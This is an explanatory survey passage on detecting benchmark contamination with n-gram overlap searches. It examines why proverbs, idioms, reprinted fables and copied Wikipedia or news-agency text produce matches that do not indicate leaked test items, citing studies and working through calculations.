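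Two invented strings of 13 words show how much p can vary. In the first, every word has a 1 in 100 chance of following the words before it, so p = (1/100)¹³ = 10⁻²⁶. The expected number of occurrences is 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²⁶ = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the string should not occur even in a corpus a billion times as large.

The second string is a saying. Suppose its first five words have a joint probability of 10⁻⁷. A reader who has seen those five can nearly complete the saying, so suppose each of the other eight words has a probability of 75%. Their joint probability is 0.75⁸, or about 0.1, so p is about 10⁻⁸ and the saying should occur about 1,800 times. A match on the first string would be strong evidence of copying and a match on the saying almost none, but a 13-gram search treats both alike.

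In Aerni and colleagues' data, 50-character strings from the human texts tended to be more predictable if they also occurred on the web. Their median perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices a model has at each token, was 278 for strings that occurred on the web and 415 for strings that did not. If such a string has ten tokens, the typical matching string is about 55 times as probable as the typical non-matching one.

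The formula applies only when people arrive at the same words independently. People also copy existing passages, so a string with p = 10⁻²⁶ can appear on a thousand pages. The estimate of p is also unreliable for sayings, because a model that processes only four words at a time and was trained on a collection without the saying will rate it as far less likely than a person would. A string that fails the 5% test was therefore probably copied, but the source could be a proverb or a news report as easily as a test item.

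Merrill and colleagues used similar reasoning to find the length at which chance matches should disappear. They assumed that 90% of tokens are uncertain, with a probability of at most about 0.29 each, and concluded that almost all strings of 23 or more tokens should be new to the Pile. The last step of their derivation multiplies the probability by 0.9, which seems to be a mistake, because the 0.9 should multiply the exponent. With that corrected, strings must be at least about 28 tokens long before the derivation guarantees that fewer than 1% of them already appear in the Pile. This does not affect their conclusion about the validation set, because many of the matches there were 50 or 100 tokens long.

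Shorter matches turn up even in small parts of a corpus. Oh and colleagues divided the Pile's training batches into 143 chunks of about 2.1 billion tokens and compared each with all their reading passages, about 166,000 tokens. Of these chunks, 125 shared a string of at least 12 tokens with the passages. Some of the matches may come from copies of the passages, which include chapters of a 1920 Agatha Christie novel, so the count may overstate coincidental overlap.

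### Larger and more recent collections

The Pile is small by current standards. The K2 Team's training text, at 22 trillion tokens, is about 66 times as large. The formula suggests that this difference has little effect on the length of matches in unpredictable text. If N grows a hundredfold, adding one word with a 1 in 100 chance to the phrase brings the expected number of matches back to where it was. For text in which each word has a 75% chance, it takes 16 more words. Larger corpora should therefore lengthen the matches on sayings and boilerplate much more than those on ordinary prose.

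Nobody seems to have published a curve like Merrill and colleagues' for a corpus of several trillion tokens. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction with corpora of 2.6 and 4.2 trillion tokens. But it used only passages in which a sample of 15-grams had no match, so its figures would understate the overlap of ordinary new writing.

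In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to make a model stop reproducing a given song or book. They searched several recent training collections for lyrics and found that some songs overlapped with a collection older than the songs themselves. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd lay in 7-gram matches because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Other new songs matched forum posts, reviews and religious texts. The researchers picked these cases as examples, so they do not show how common such overlap is. However, one quotation was enough to bring a new song to about 20% overlap, the level at which Xu and colleagues, who search for somewhat longer strings, call a test item suspicious.

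Jha and colleagues also show that new text can quickly become unsafe to use as a baseline. Morgan Wallen's song "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and 50-gram matches in the January 2025 Common Crawl snapshot already covered the whole song. A benchmark published a few weeks before a crawl could leak just as quickly.

Recent held-out sets have the same weakness as the Pile's. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word collection of Polish from before 1918. Its compilers set aside 2,944 documents at random and found that 51 of them, or 1.7%, had at least 90% of their 5-word strings in the training part. They moved every document with 50% or more overlap back into training and repeated the check until none was left, which took three rounds and removed 180 documents. The remaining set is better for testing a model, but it can no longer show how much Polish texts normally overlap, because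 the compilers selected it for low overlap.

*Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) reports that 2.67% of the 13-grams in held-out web pages also occurred in an index of only 1.9 billion tokens from the same collection. This is higher than the rate Merrill and colleagues found for shorter strings in the whole Pile. The matches include quotations and boilerplate, and probably near-copies of the kind found in other held-out sets.

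The baseline overlap can be zero for a small, specialised collection. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared its 28,112 mathematical texts with about 1,100 benchmark problems, including 143 collected between December 2025 and April 2026, and found no shared 14-grams. The paper tested the search by adding 71 exact copies from its own collection to the problems, and the search found all 71. A single 14-gram match in a collection of this size would be unusual enough to check, whereas a match in trillions of words of web text may be only a saying.

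## Idioms and proverbs

An idiom is a group of words whose meaning does not follow from the meanings of its parts. People who are "crying over spilt milk" are regretting something they cannot undo. A speaker can reword most sentences without losing much, but "weeping over spilled cream" would confuse people. Anyone who uses the idiom has to keep its usual words, so writers who have never read each other's work produce the same string. Proverbs, such as "half a loaf is better than none", are whole sentences of advice. Their meaning is often easier to work out, but people quote them, so they keep the wording too.

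*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) uses idioms to study how language models retrieve memorised text, because idioms leave little choice of words. Someone who knows the idiom will finish "crying over spilt" with "milk", whatever the conversation is about, while someone who had never met it might say "wine", "water" or "juice".

The wording of idioms does vary a little. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (2026), which counts idioms in training text, needed 56 queries for "break somebody's heart" to cover four forms of the verb, seven possessives, and both "heart" and "hearts". The list still omits "breaks", and no list could include every name that might replace "somebody". An n-gram search finds a shared idiom only if both texts use the same form, but this hardly matters on the web, where common idioms probably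 appear in most of their forms.

Most of the idioms tested in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (2024) occurred fewer than 200,000 times in a web corpus of 52 billion words, and the largest group occurred fewer than 100,000 times. An idiom that occurred 50,000 times would appear about once in every million words. If it were long enough to contain a 13-gram, OpenAI's 10-document rule for GPT-3 would have left it in the training text.

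### How long a saying has to be to cause a match

Few idioms are long enough to fill a window of 13 words, or even one of 8. IDIOMEM, the collection that Haviv and colleagues built, contains 814 English idioms with an average length of 4.7 words. That average is high because they left out idioms of fewer than four words, which were nearly half of their candidates. *CLIX* (Gluck, von der Wense and Pacheco, 2025) gives an average of about 3.7 words for the 6,218 idioms in the Oxford Dictionary of Idioms. "Crying over spilt milk" is too short to contain a 5-gram. People usually put "it's no use" before it, and the longer phrase contains three 5-grams.

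Proverbs are often longer than idioms, and they can make up a large part of a short item. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (Liu, Koto and colleagues, 2023) presents MAPS, a test built from proverbs in six languages. Each item is a short conversation containing a proverb, and the model has to choose between two interpretations. In one English item, one person has missed a promotion but got a raise, and the other replies, "Of course, half a loaf is better than none."

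This conversation has 27 words, including the two speaker labels, and the last seven are the proverb. Suppose the proverb is the only part of the conversation that occurs in the training text. The table shows how many n-grams match, and how many would match if the horse-to-water saying replaced the proverb.

| Window | Half a loaf (7 of 27 words) | Horse to water (13 of 33 words) |
|---|---|---|
| n = 5 | 3 of 23 n-grams match (13%) | 9 of 29 match (31%) |
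| n = 8 | 0 of 20 match | 6 of 26 match (23%) |
| n = 13 | 0 of 15 match | 1 of 21 matches (5%) |

The any-match rule flags both versions when it uses 5-word windows, but only the version with the longer saying when it uses 13-word windows. An 80% coverage threshold flags neither version at any window length.

In practice the counts would be a little higher. A 5-gram search would probably flag this item even without a proverb, because ordinary strings such as "but at least I got" are common. At n = 8, a match also depends on the words before the proverb. "Of course" is a natural way to introduce a saying, and a web page containing "of course, half a loaf is better than none" would match two 8-grams.

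Some tests give the model little except the proverb itself. If the whole item is "half a loaf is better than none", all three of its 5-grams match training text, so its coverage is 100%, the same as for a leaked item. A search with 8-word windows cannot check this item because it has only seven words.

A few sayings are long enough to produce many 13-gram matches. "Give a man a fish and you feed him for a day; teach a man to fish and you feed him for a lifetime" has 24 words and therefore twelve 13-grams. But sayings may be a minor cause of matches at this length. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) gives five examples from a list of common 13-grams that the language model's developers tried not to remove, and all five are sets of answer options from multiple-choice questions.

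### The last-word completion test

To test whether a model has memorised an idiom, researchers often give it all but the last word and count the idiom as memorised if the model supplies that word. The test works only if the model could not have guessed the word, so Haviv and colleagues removed idioms with predictable endings. They dropped "go back to the drawing board", for example, because other models could predict "board" from only part of the phrase. They also dropped idioms whose last word was too close in meaning to an earlier one, since a model might finish "raining cats and" with "dogs" without having seen the idiom.

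In a test of 814 idioms, two versions of GPT-2 completed 44.7% and 48.2% of them, and two versions of BERT completed 28.3% and 37.5%. BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, repeated the test with larger models and a collection of 64,660 idioms in six languages, after similar filtering. In English, completion rates ranged from 67.2% for GPT-4o to 80.4% for Aya-Expanse-32B. In Turkish, they ranged from 22.3% for Qwen2.5-32B to 45.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models may not memorise more idioms, but they scored the models in different ways. Aya-Expanse and Qwen2.5 passed if the start of the right word was among their five most probable continuations. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to produce it in at least one of five attempts, with settings that make the attempts nearly identical. The second test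 is harder, which could account for GPT-4o's low rate.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models knew what the idioms meant. Each question offered five meanings, and a model got credit only if it chose the right one in three different orderings of the options. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and language | Correct on memorised idioms | Correct on unmemorised idioms |
|---|---|---|
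| GPT-4o, English | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o, Turkish | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, English | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B, Korean | 60.1% | 46.6% |

Every model did better on memorised idioms in every language, by 3.8 to 15.8 points. Some of this difference may have little to do with remembering the wording, because the idioms a model can complete are probably more common, and the web likely contains more explanations of them. The results for unmemorised idioms seem more informative. GPT-4o answered correctly for 90% of the English idioms it had failed to complete, so it did not need to recall the exact wording to know or work out the meaning.

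Kim and colleagues conclude that models combine memory with reasoning. The models did better on idioms whose meaning they rated as easier to infer from the words, and on idioms shown in an example sentence.

### Why a completed saying does not reveal a leaked item

If a model completes a proverb, that shows at most that its training text contained the proverb. A proverb in a benchmark file also appears on thousands of other pages, so the model would complete it just as well without having trained on the file. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) makes a related distinction between common knowledge and the memory of one rare text, and looks for training examples whose presence or absence has a large effect on the model. A page with a well-known idiom would have almost no effect, because so many other pages contain the same idiom.

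An invented calculation shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a proverb item has leaked, and that the model completes the proverb 99% of the time if it has and 94% of the time if it has not. After a correct completion, the chance of leakage is

0.05 × 0.99 ÷ (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.94) = 5.3%,

which is hardly more than before. Now take an ordinary sentence that the model completes 60% of the time if it has leaked and 1% of the time if it has not. The same calculation gives 76%.

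An obscure proverb would be somewhat better evidence of a leak than a famous one. However, *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) notes that models can memorise some texts after a handful of exposures. A model might therefore memorise even an obscure proverb from a few proverb dictionaries.

Models can even complete items they have never seen. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) gave seven models the beginnings of problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. None of the models could have seen these problems in training, but some of their completions were still close enough to the originals to be flagged as signs of leakage. One possible cause is stock endings such as "Express your answer as a common fraction", which occurs 6,519 times in the training text of OLMo 2. But style shared between problems explained only 21%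 of the 384 flags. More often the beginning of a problem largely determined the rest, as when the last words repeated a quantity already defined. Proverbs are an extreme case, since anyone who knows the saying can complete it from the first half.

### Completing a line with and without its dialogue

*Proverbs Run in Pairs* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) studies how well models translate proverbs. Many of its examples come from film and television subtitles, which are often included in training text, so the researchers needed a test that would not mistake a familiar proverb for a leaked item. They reasoned that a model can complete a proverb without knowing the scene it comes from, but should need the preceding dialogue to reproduce an ordinary line from a particular film.

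They cut each line in two and had the model complete it twice, once after the preceding dialogue and once without it. For each attempt, they measured the longest sequence of words that the completion shared with the missing part, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. Their contamination rate is

(match with dialogue − match without dialogue) ÷ length of the missing part,

with negative results set to zero.

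If a character says, "Come on, it's no use crying over spilt milk," and the model sees only the first five words, it will probably supply "crying over spilt milk" with or without the dialogue, so the rate is (4 − 4) ÷ 4 = 0. For the line "Tell your brother the ferry leaves Dover at nine", cut after "the", the rate is (5 − 0) ÷ 5 = 1 if the model supplies all five missing words with the dialogue and none without it.

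Wang and colleagues say in their main text that they divide by the length of the utterance, but the formula in their appendix divides only by the length of the missing part. The formula is probably right, because dividing by the whole utterance would allow a rate above 0.9 only when the model had seen less than a tenth of it.

They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and counted the lines with a rate above 0.9:

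| Model | English | German | Chinese | Indonesian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.5% | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0% |

The shares tend to be higher in languages with more text on the web, as expected if they reflect memorised subtitles. They did not correlate significantly with translation quality, and Wang and colleagues conclude that leakage did not bias their results.

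The conclusion is plausible, but these shares are better read as a minimum. The threshold is very strict. If the missing part has ten words or fewer, a rate above 0.9 requires the model to get every word right with the dialogue and none right without it. In the ferry example, guessing "leaves" without the dialogue would lower the rate to 0.8. The models were also small, while the best translators in the study included the much larger Llama-3.1 70B, which may have memorised more. The 0% for Bengali means little, because the finished collection has only 50 lines with a Bengali version. Even if 5% of such lines were memorised, a sample of 50 would contain no memorised lines about 8% of the time.

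The subtraction can also miss memorised lines. A model that has memorised a whole film will still get a rate near zero on lines that consist of a famous proverb, because it completes those without the dialogue too. The method can therefore show that completing a proverb is not evidence of a leak, but it cannot show that the line containing the proverb did not leak. A high rate also does not prove that a complete test item leaked, because an item here is a line with its translation, and the model completed the line in only one language.

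*How Much Is Left Matters* uses other models as the control. It counts a close completion as suspicious only if models from other developers typically fail to produce it. A well-known proverb would not be flagged, because nearly all models can complete it. The check removed most flags for six of the seven models, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still had 9.8% to 12.0% of the problems in MATH-500 flagged, depending on how much of each problem it was given. For models outside the Qwen2.5 family, the range was 0.2% to 3.4%. However, this control misses items that have leaked into every developer's training text.

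### Whether a proverb test should reward recall

Some proverb tests are meant to measure whether a model knows the sayings. *BRoverbs* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, in English and four languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea, that includes fill-in-the-blank questions about the usual wording of proverbs. Models, like people, learn that wording by encountering it, so a model trained on text without the proverbs could only guess the answers.

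A model can recall a proverb without understanding it, so a good score may overstate its understanding. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 common Italian proverbs and 13 models, the newest from mid-2025. The models completed between 67% and 96% of the proverbs. When they instead had to choose between four false endings and "none of the other answers", which was always correct, they scored between 4% and 86%. Llama 4 Maverick fell from 88% to 6%, though OpenAI's o3 fell only from 91% to 86%.

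Mensa and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on memorised patterns more than on understanding seems too strong. For most models, the most common mistake was choosing an ending that paraphrased the real one. For the Italian version of "all that glitters is not gold", one of the false endings also means "what shines". Choosing it breaks the instruction to complete the proverb exactly, but is not a misunderstanding of the proverb. Other mistakes were errors of recall. Qwen 3 incorrectly recalled the Italian for "far from the eyes, far from the heart" as ending "close to the heart", and chose that.

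MAPS (2023) is a more direct test because the model has to interpret the proverb in a conversation. In English, where guessing would give 50%, BLOOMZ 7.1B correctly interpreted 77.2% of the proverbs it could complete and 65.1% of those it could not. The stronger mT0-XXL scored 86.2% and 84.3%, and in Chinese it did slightly worse on the proverbs it had memorised than on the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on the conversation than on memory when they have both. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also finds that context partly makes up for limited knowledge of idioms. *MasalBench* (2026) reports that models did well on Persian proverbs in context and that most of their errors were plausible misreadings.

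Newer tests require more than recognition. For *WISDOM*, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) collected 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties and had models explain a sample of them in English. Native speakers rated the explanations from 0 to 1, giving Gemini 3 Flash an average of 0.79 and GPT-5.4 0.70. When the models had to supply an equivalent proverb in another language, none matched the reference answer exactly more than 1.4% of the time, though there may often be several good equivalents. Recalling the original proverb's wording is not enough for either task, but many websites also explain proverbs, so a model could still have memorised an explanation.

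The objection about understanding is fair for tests that claim to measure it, but it concerns test design, not leakage. A model that has read "half a loaf is better than none" on a thousand websites has not thereby seen the MAPS item about the promotion. That item can still leak if somebody posts the conversation with its two interpretations. To check, an evaluator can leave out the proverb and search for the words written for the test. In the promotion item, this leaves 20 words, which contain eight 13-grams. A match on any of these 13-grams would be a good reason to open the page.

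## Fables, folktales and other retold stories

A fable is much longer than a proverb, and people either retell its plot in their own words or copy a published version. A retelling shares few long n-grams with earlier versions, while a reprint shares nearly all of its long n-grams with the version it copies.

### Retelling and reprinting a fable

In Aesop's "The Wolf and the Lamb", a wolf accuses a lamb of one offence after another. The lamb answers every charge, and the wolf eats it anyway. Project Gutenberg, a free online library, released George Fyler Townsend's 1867 translation, *Aesop's Fables*, in 1991. It also carries V. S. Vernon Jones's *Aesop's Fables; a new translation*. The Vernon Jones version of this fable also appears in Infoplease's *The Wolf and the Lamb*.

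The two translations are very close. Townsend's wolf begins, "Sirrah, last year you grossly insulted me," and Vernon Jones's begins, "Last year, sirrah, you grossly insulted me." Both openings use the same seven words, but the longest run they share is the four-word "you grossly insulted me", so they have no 5-gram in common.

The first 80 words of Townsend's version end with the lamb's reply that it has not yet tasted grass. Vernon Jones's version shares two of their 76 5-grams, both from the words "the wolf you feed in my", and none of their 68 13-grams. The table compares these counts with those for two copies of Townsend's text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

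| Townsend's text compared with | Shared 5-grams | Shared 13-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Jones's translation ("The Wolf and the Lamb", first 80 words) | 2 of 76 | 0 of 68 |
| An exact copy (the same 80 words) | 76 of 76 | 68 of 68 |
| A slightly edited copy ("The Wolf and the Crane", first 58 words) | 41 of 54 | 25 of 46 |

The exact copy is a file of *Aesop's Fables* on the website of Princeton's computer science department. The edited one is *Wolf And The Crane* at Read Book Online, which replaces "who had" with "having" and "mouth" with "throat", and omits another "had". These three small changes remove 21 of the 46 matching 13-grams.

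Townsend's translation is in the public domain, so anyone may reprint it. Project Gutenberg's page for the book, *Three hundred Aesop's fables*, lists 11,867 downloads in 30 days. A large web crawl probably contains many copies.

Folktales also have formulas and refrains that storytellers repeat word for word. Larson (2026) quotes several in *Talking to Extraordinary Objects*. "Once upon a time" is too short to fill a 5-gram, and "what big ears you have" fills exactly one. The ogre's rhyme in "Jack and the Beanstalk", which begins "Fee-fi-fo-fum, I smell the blood of an Englishman", has 23 words, so it contains eleven 13-grams. Two otherwise different tellings of that story would match under an any-match rule if both included the rhyme.

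Even refrains can change in translation. In the English version of "Snow White" that Larson uses, the queen speaks to her "Looking-glass", but many readers know the line as "Mirror, mirror on the wall".

### Catalogues that number plots

Folklorists use catalogues to identify a plot regardless of its wording. The Aarne–Thompson–Uther index gives a number to each recurring plot, or tale type. Nakawake and Sato (2019) analysed its animal tales, numbered 1 to 299, in *Systematic quantitative analyses reveal the folk-zoological knowledge embedded in folktales*. Number 60 is the tale of a fox and a crane who invite each other. Number 34A, about a dog that drops its meat for the reflection, is also the plot of Townsend's "The Dog and the Shadow".

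Nakawake and Sato point out that characters can differ between regions, so a coyote may replace a fox. Searching for characters' names would therefore miss some retellings too.

The Perry Index, from a 1952 collection by Ben Edwin Perry, numbers the fables attributed to Aesop. In "The Wolf and the Crane" (Perry 156), a crane pulls a bone out of a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. Dickinson College Commentaries' *The Wolf and the Crane* retells the fable in Latin verse and refers readers to Perry 156 for other versions. It shares no n-grams with the English versions, but its moral, "Nil prodest prodesse malis" (roughly, "It does no good to do good to the wicked"), is much the same.

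### MORABLES, a benchmark made from fables

*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition. A model reads a fable and chooses its moral from five options. The fables average 133.4 words. A 133-word fable contains 121 13-grams, so a single reprint in the training text can produce more than a hundred matches. The morals average 11.6 words, so a moral of average length is too short to contain a 13-gram.

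Several of the books and websites that Marcuzzo and colleagues used contain the same stories, so they had to remove duplicates. They compared the texts with two similarity scores. Word intersection over union is

distinct words that both texts contain ÷ distinct words that either text contains.

One score ignores word order, so the two versions of the wolf's accusation score 7 ÷ 7 = 1 even though they share no 5-gram. The other, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, which helps when a translator has chosen synonyms. For Aesop's fables, the researchers also checked the Perry numbers. These steps keep the same story from appearing twice in the benchmark, but they do not show whether it was in a model's training data.

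Marcuzzo and colleagues assume that models have seen most of the fables, because the stories are old, well known and freely available online. They acknowledge that some obscure ones may be missing from the training text. They also think it very likely that models have seen the morals, and list this as the benchmark's main limitation.

### Tracing one fable and its moral

The example item, "The Wolf and the Crane", shows how the fable and its answer can reach the training text separately. The benchmark's version has 105 words, and its correct option is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." The table compares the item with three web pages.

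| Web page | Matching 13-grams from the fable | Moral on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Twain Studies' *The Wolf and the Crane* | 93 of 93 | A similar lesson in other words |
| Library of Congress' *The Wolf & the Crane* | 0 of 93 | The correct option, word for word |
| *The Wolf and the Crane* on Lit2Go (Townsend's translation) | 0 of 93 | A longer moral with some of the same words |

A 13-gram search would flag the item because of the first page. It would miss the second page, which has the exact answer, because that page retells the story in other words and its seven-word moral is too short to match. The first page still reveals the answer, since anyone who remembers its warning not to expect a scoundrel to reward a job well done would choose the right option.

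A coverage rule might not flag the item. With its five options, the item has 145 words and 133 13-grams. If only the fable occurs in the training text, 93 of those 13-grams match, so coverage is 70%, which is below an 80% threshold.

This differs from the reading tests in the GPT-3 audit, where the training text contained the passages but, as far as the inspectors could tell, not the questions, which Wikipedia paragraphs don't include. Fables are often printed with their morals. Of the first 40 fables in Townsend's book, 23 end with a moral, some of them with a proverb such as "Look before you leap". The Literature Page's copy of *The Wolf and the Crane* also includes the moral.

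MORABLES includes only fables for which the researchers found a moral, and it uses the same question for each one. A page with the fable and its moral therefore gives a model nearly everything it needs to answer, even if nobody has posted the benchmark file.

Human annotators checked the items, and the researchers replaced the moral (the correct option) or a wrong option in 152 of them, for example when a moral expressed outdated values. At least 557 items should therefore still have the moral from the source.

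The models do not usually reproduce that moral when they write their own. In a separate test, three models wrote morals with an average BERTScore between 0.22 and 0.29 against the original, where identical sentences would score 1. This is some evidence against word-for-word recall. But different editions print different morals, as with "The Wolf and the Crane", so a model could still be recalling one that the benchmark does not use.

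### Changing the characters and adding sentences

Marcuzzo and colleagues altered the fables to make simple recall less useful. They replaced characters and objects with plausible alternatives, so the mountain that gives birth to a mouse became a volcano that gives birth to a rat. They inserted adjectives from another fable and offered that fable's moral as a wrong answer. They also added empty statements such as "It is what it is" at the beginning or end, each with a matching wrong moral, such as "Accept things as they are".

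The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models from 2024.

| Change to the fable | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 73.6% |
| Characters replaced | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Adjectives inserted | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| Sentence added at the start | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Sentence added at the end | 80.0% | 68.9% |
| Sentences added at both ends | 75.7% | 65.0% |
| All of these | 71.7% | 63.1% |

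Replacing the characters lowered the scores by less than 2 points. This suggests that the models do not simply associate certain animals with certain morals, but they may still remember the stories. Replacing every "wolf" and "crane" in the example item changes nine words and leaves only 19 of its 93 13-grams intact. That would greatly reduce the item's coverage in a search, but anyone who knew the fable would still recognise it.

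The added sentences had a larger effect. With all the changes together, GPT-4o's score fell by 12.3 points, and it chose one of the newly added wrong morals about 11% of the time. Distraction seems to explain the lower scores better than memorisation, which Marcuzzo and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. If GPT-4o had been answering from memory of the original moral, an irrelevant sentence should have made little difference.

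This does not show that the models worked out the morals of the unaltered fables. A model might rely on memory when the text is familiar and rely more on the wording when something is odd. Marcuzzo and colleagues think newly written stories would be a better test, though more expensive to produce.

Models can sometimes identify a fable's moral without reading the fable. In an easier version of their task, Marcuzzo and colleagues asked models to choose between the real moral and its opposite, such as "Honesty is the best policy" and "Dishonesty is the best policy". Five models chose correctly 89.8% to 94.2% of the time without the story and 92.7% to 97.6% of the time with it. The real morals are often familiar proverbs, and most of their opposites are bad advice. The researchers left this version out of the final benchmark, where the wrong options are more plausible.

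### Newly written stories and excerpts from books

OpenAI's 2020 audit of GPT-3 included three tests made from stories, and their overlap with the training text varied widely. In StoryCloze, a model chooses the right ending for a short story about everyday life. Crowdworkers wrote the stories for the test, and only 2 of 1,871 items (0.1%) shared a 13-gram with the training text. If the training text had contained the test file, nearly every item would have matched.

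The StoryCloze result is also a useful baseline. Thousands of people have written about missed buses and birthday parties, but even under an any-match rule, almost no 13-word strings from these stories appeared elsewhere. But the stories are only a few sentences long, so each had few chances to match.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, so training text that includes the passage also includes the answer. The audit flagged 2,209 of its 5,153 items (43%). OpenAI concluded that much of this overlap was real leakage, but GPT-3 scored 86.9% on the flagged items and 86.0% on the rest. With groups of this size, a difference of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance.

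OpenAI also noted that presenting the task with a blank to fill in ruled out the simplest kind of recall, which is continuing a memorised passage. Without the blank, the difference was 1.3 points, still within the range of chance. The comparison could have missed a small benefit, but it gives little sign that GPT-3 gained from having the novels in its training text.

In the Children's Book Test, a model fills in a missing word in an excerpt from a children's book. OpenAI left the test out of its paper because nearly all of it was in the training text.

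### Discounting phrases that unrelated stories share

A more recent study, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), used unrelated stories to discount common phrases. It examined how fiction by language models differs from fiction by people. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, had a model summarise each story's premise as a writing prompt, and gave the prompts to five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wanted to know whether the models had copied from the original stories, since copying could make the models' writing look more human.

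The researchers looked for 13-grams that each generated story shared with the human story behind its prompt. Two stories may share a cliché, such as "she let out a breath she did not know she had been holding", which is 13 words long. A cliché that unrelated stories also share is not a sign of copying, so the researchers also compared the generated stories with mismatched human stories and counted only the overlap beyond that baseline.

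After this correction, 352 of 50,672 pairs, or 0.7%, were flagged. The rates ranged from 0.43% for Kimi K2.5 to 1.17% for Gemini 3 Flash. Only 73 pairs met a stricter test, which required several shared 8-grams and a common run of at least 30 tokens. The strongest cases were mostly classics that publishers have reprinted many times, such as "The Yellow Wallpaper", "The Legend of Sleepy Hollow" and *Heart of Darkness*.

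The other 99.3% of pairs had no 13-gram in common beyond the phrases discounted by the control, even though the stories averaged 4,753 words and the prompts kept the main characters and setting. A retold plot can therefore share little wording with the original. This is a loose form of retelling, though, because a model writing from a short prompt has more freedom than a translator.

Russell and colleagues audited what models wrote, not benchmark items, and they caution that overlap does not prove a particular story was in the training text. Their results on telling human and AI fiction apart hardly changed when they removed the prompts with flagged stories.

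An evaluator could adapt the control to a story benchmark by ignoring n-grams that also occur in unrelated stories. This would remove clichés and some common formulas, but not matches from a reprinted fable, because unrelated stories do not contain its sentences. Someone would still have to check whether the page with the fable also gives the moral.

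## Passages copied from encyclopedias and news

A copied encyclopedia paragraph or news report normally doesn't include the question that a benchmark author later writes about it, though a copied fable may include its moral. Encyclopedia and news passages still cause far more matches than proverbs do, because people copy them whole.

### How a Wikipedia paragraph reaches both sides

In the invented lighthouse example, a benchmark author copies a 120-word paragraph from Wikipedia and adds the question "Why did the last keeper leave the lighthouse?" A web crawler saves the Wikipedia article and pages from a travel site and a school site that include the same paragraph. A developer then trains a model on all three pages, none of which contains the question.

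The item has 128 words and 116 13-grams, 108 of which lie within the paragraph. This is 93% coverage, so even a coverage rule with an 80% threshold flags the item. Searching for the question separately would help if it were longer, but its eight words are too few to form a 13-gram.

Deleting the Wikipedia article from the training text would leave the other two copies. If Wikipedia's editors have since rewritten the paragraph, those copies may be the only pages that still match.

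Such copies are common. Alshomary, Völske and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia Text Reuse*, found 1.6 million cases of Wikipedia text on other sites in a sample of Common Crawl, and 100 million cases of text shared between Wikipedia articles. Their search also looked for reworded copies, so some of the matched passages may have no long n-gram in common. *TWikiL* (2022), a paper on Wikipedia links in tweets, reports that the 1.6 million cases came from 4,898 websites. It also cites an earlier study that found 136,000 pages of copied Wikipedia text on 40 sites, 86% of which copied it for profit.

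### How a news agency report reaches both sides

A news agency sells its reports to many newspapers, which may print them unchanged, shorten them or rewrite them. To study this, *METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) collected 772 texts from the Press Association, a British agency, and 944 articles on the same stories from nine newspapers that subscribed to it. The stories cover court cases and show business from July 1999 to June 2000. The labels rely on the judgement of trained journalists.

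| Label | Meaning | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly derived | All the text comes from agency copy | 300 (32%) |
| Partially derived | The text draws on agency copy and other sources | 438 (46%) |
| Non-derived | The newspaper did not use agency copy | 206 (22%) |

Even a newspaper article derived entirely from news agency copy may share no long run of words with it. In one of Clough and colleagues' examples, the agency reported on a drink-driver "who ran into the Queen Mother's official Daimler", and a tabloid wrote that the driver had "ploughed into the Queen Mother's limo". The tabloid's sentence has 19 words, and 12 of them are in runs of three to five words that also occur in the agency's sentence. Six of its 17 3-grams match, but only one of its 15 5-grams and none of its 8-grams match.

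*On Automatic Plagiarism Detection Based on n-Grams Comparison* (Barrón-Cedeño and Rosso, 2009) used 444 of the newspaper articles, in which 43% of the text was verbatim, 17% rewritten and 39% new. Windows of two or three words worked best for detecting copied sentences, because longer windows missed sentences with small changes. A 13-gram search would therefore find much less than the 43% that was verbatim.

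News articles can share phrases even when they don't draw on the same agency copy. Clough and colleagues found that independent reports of the same event tend to share strings of three or more words, for example when they quote the same person. A shared 20-word quotation produces eight matching 13-grams.

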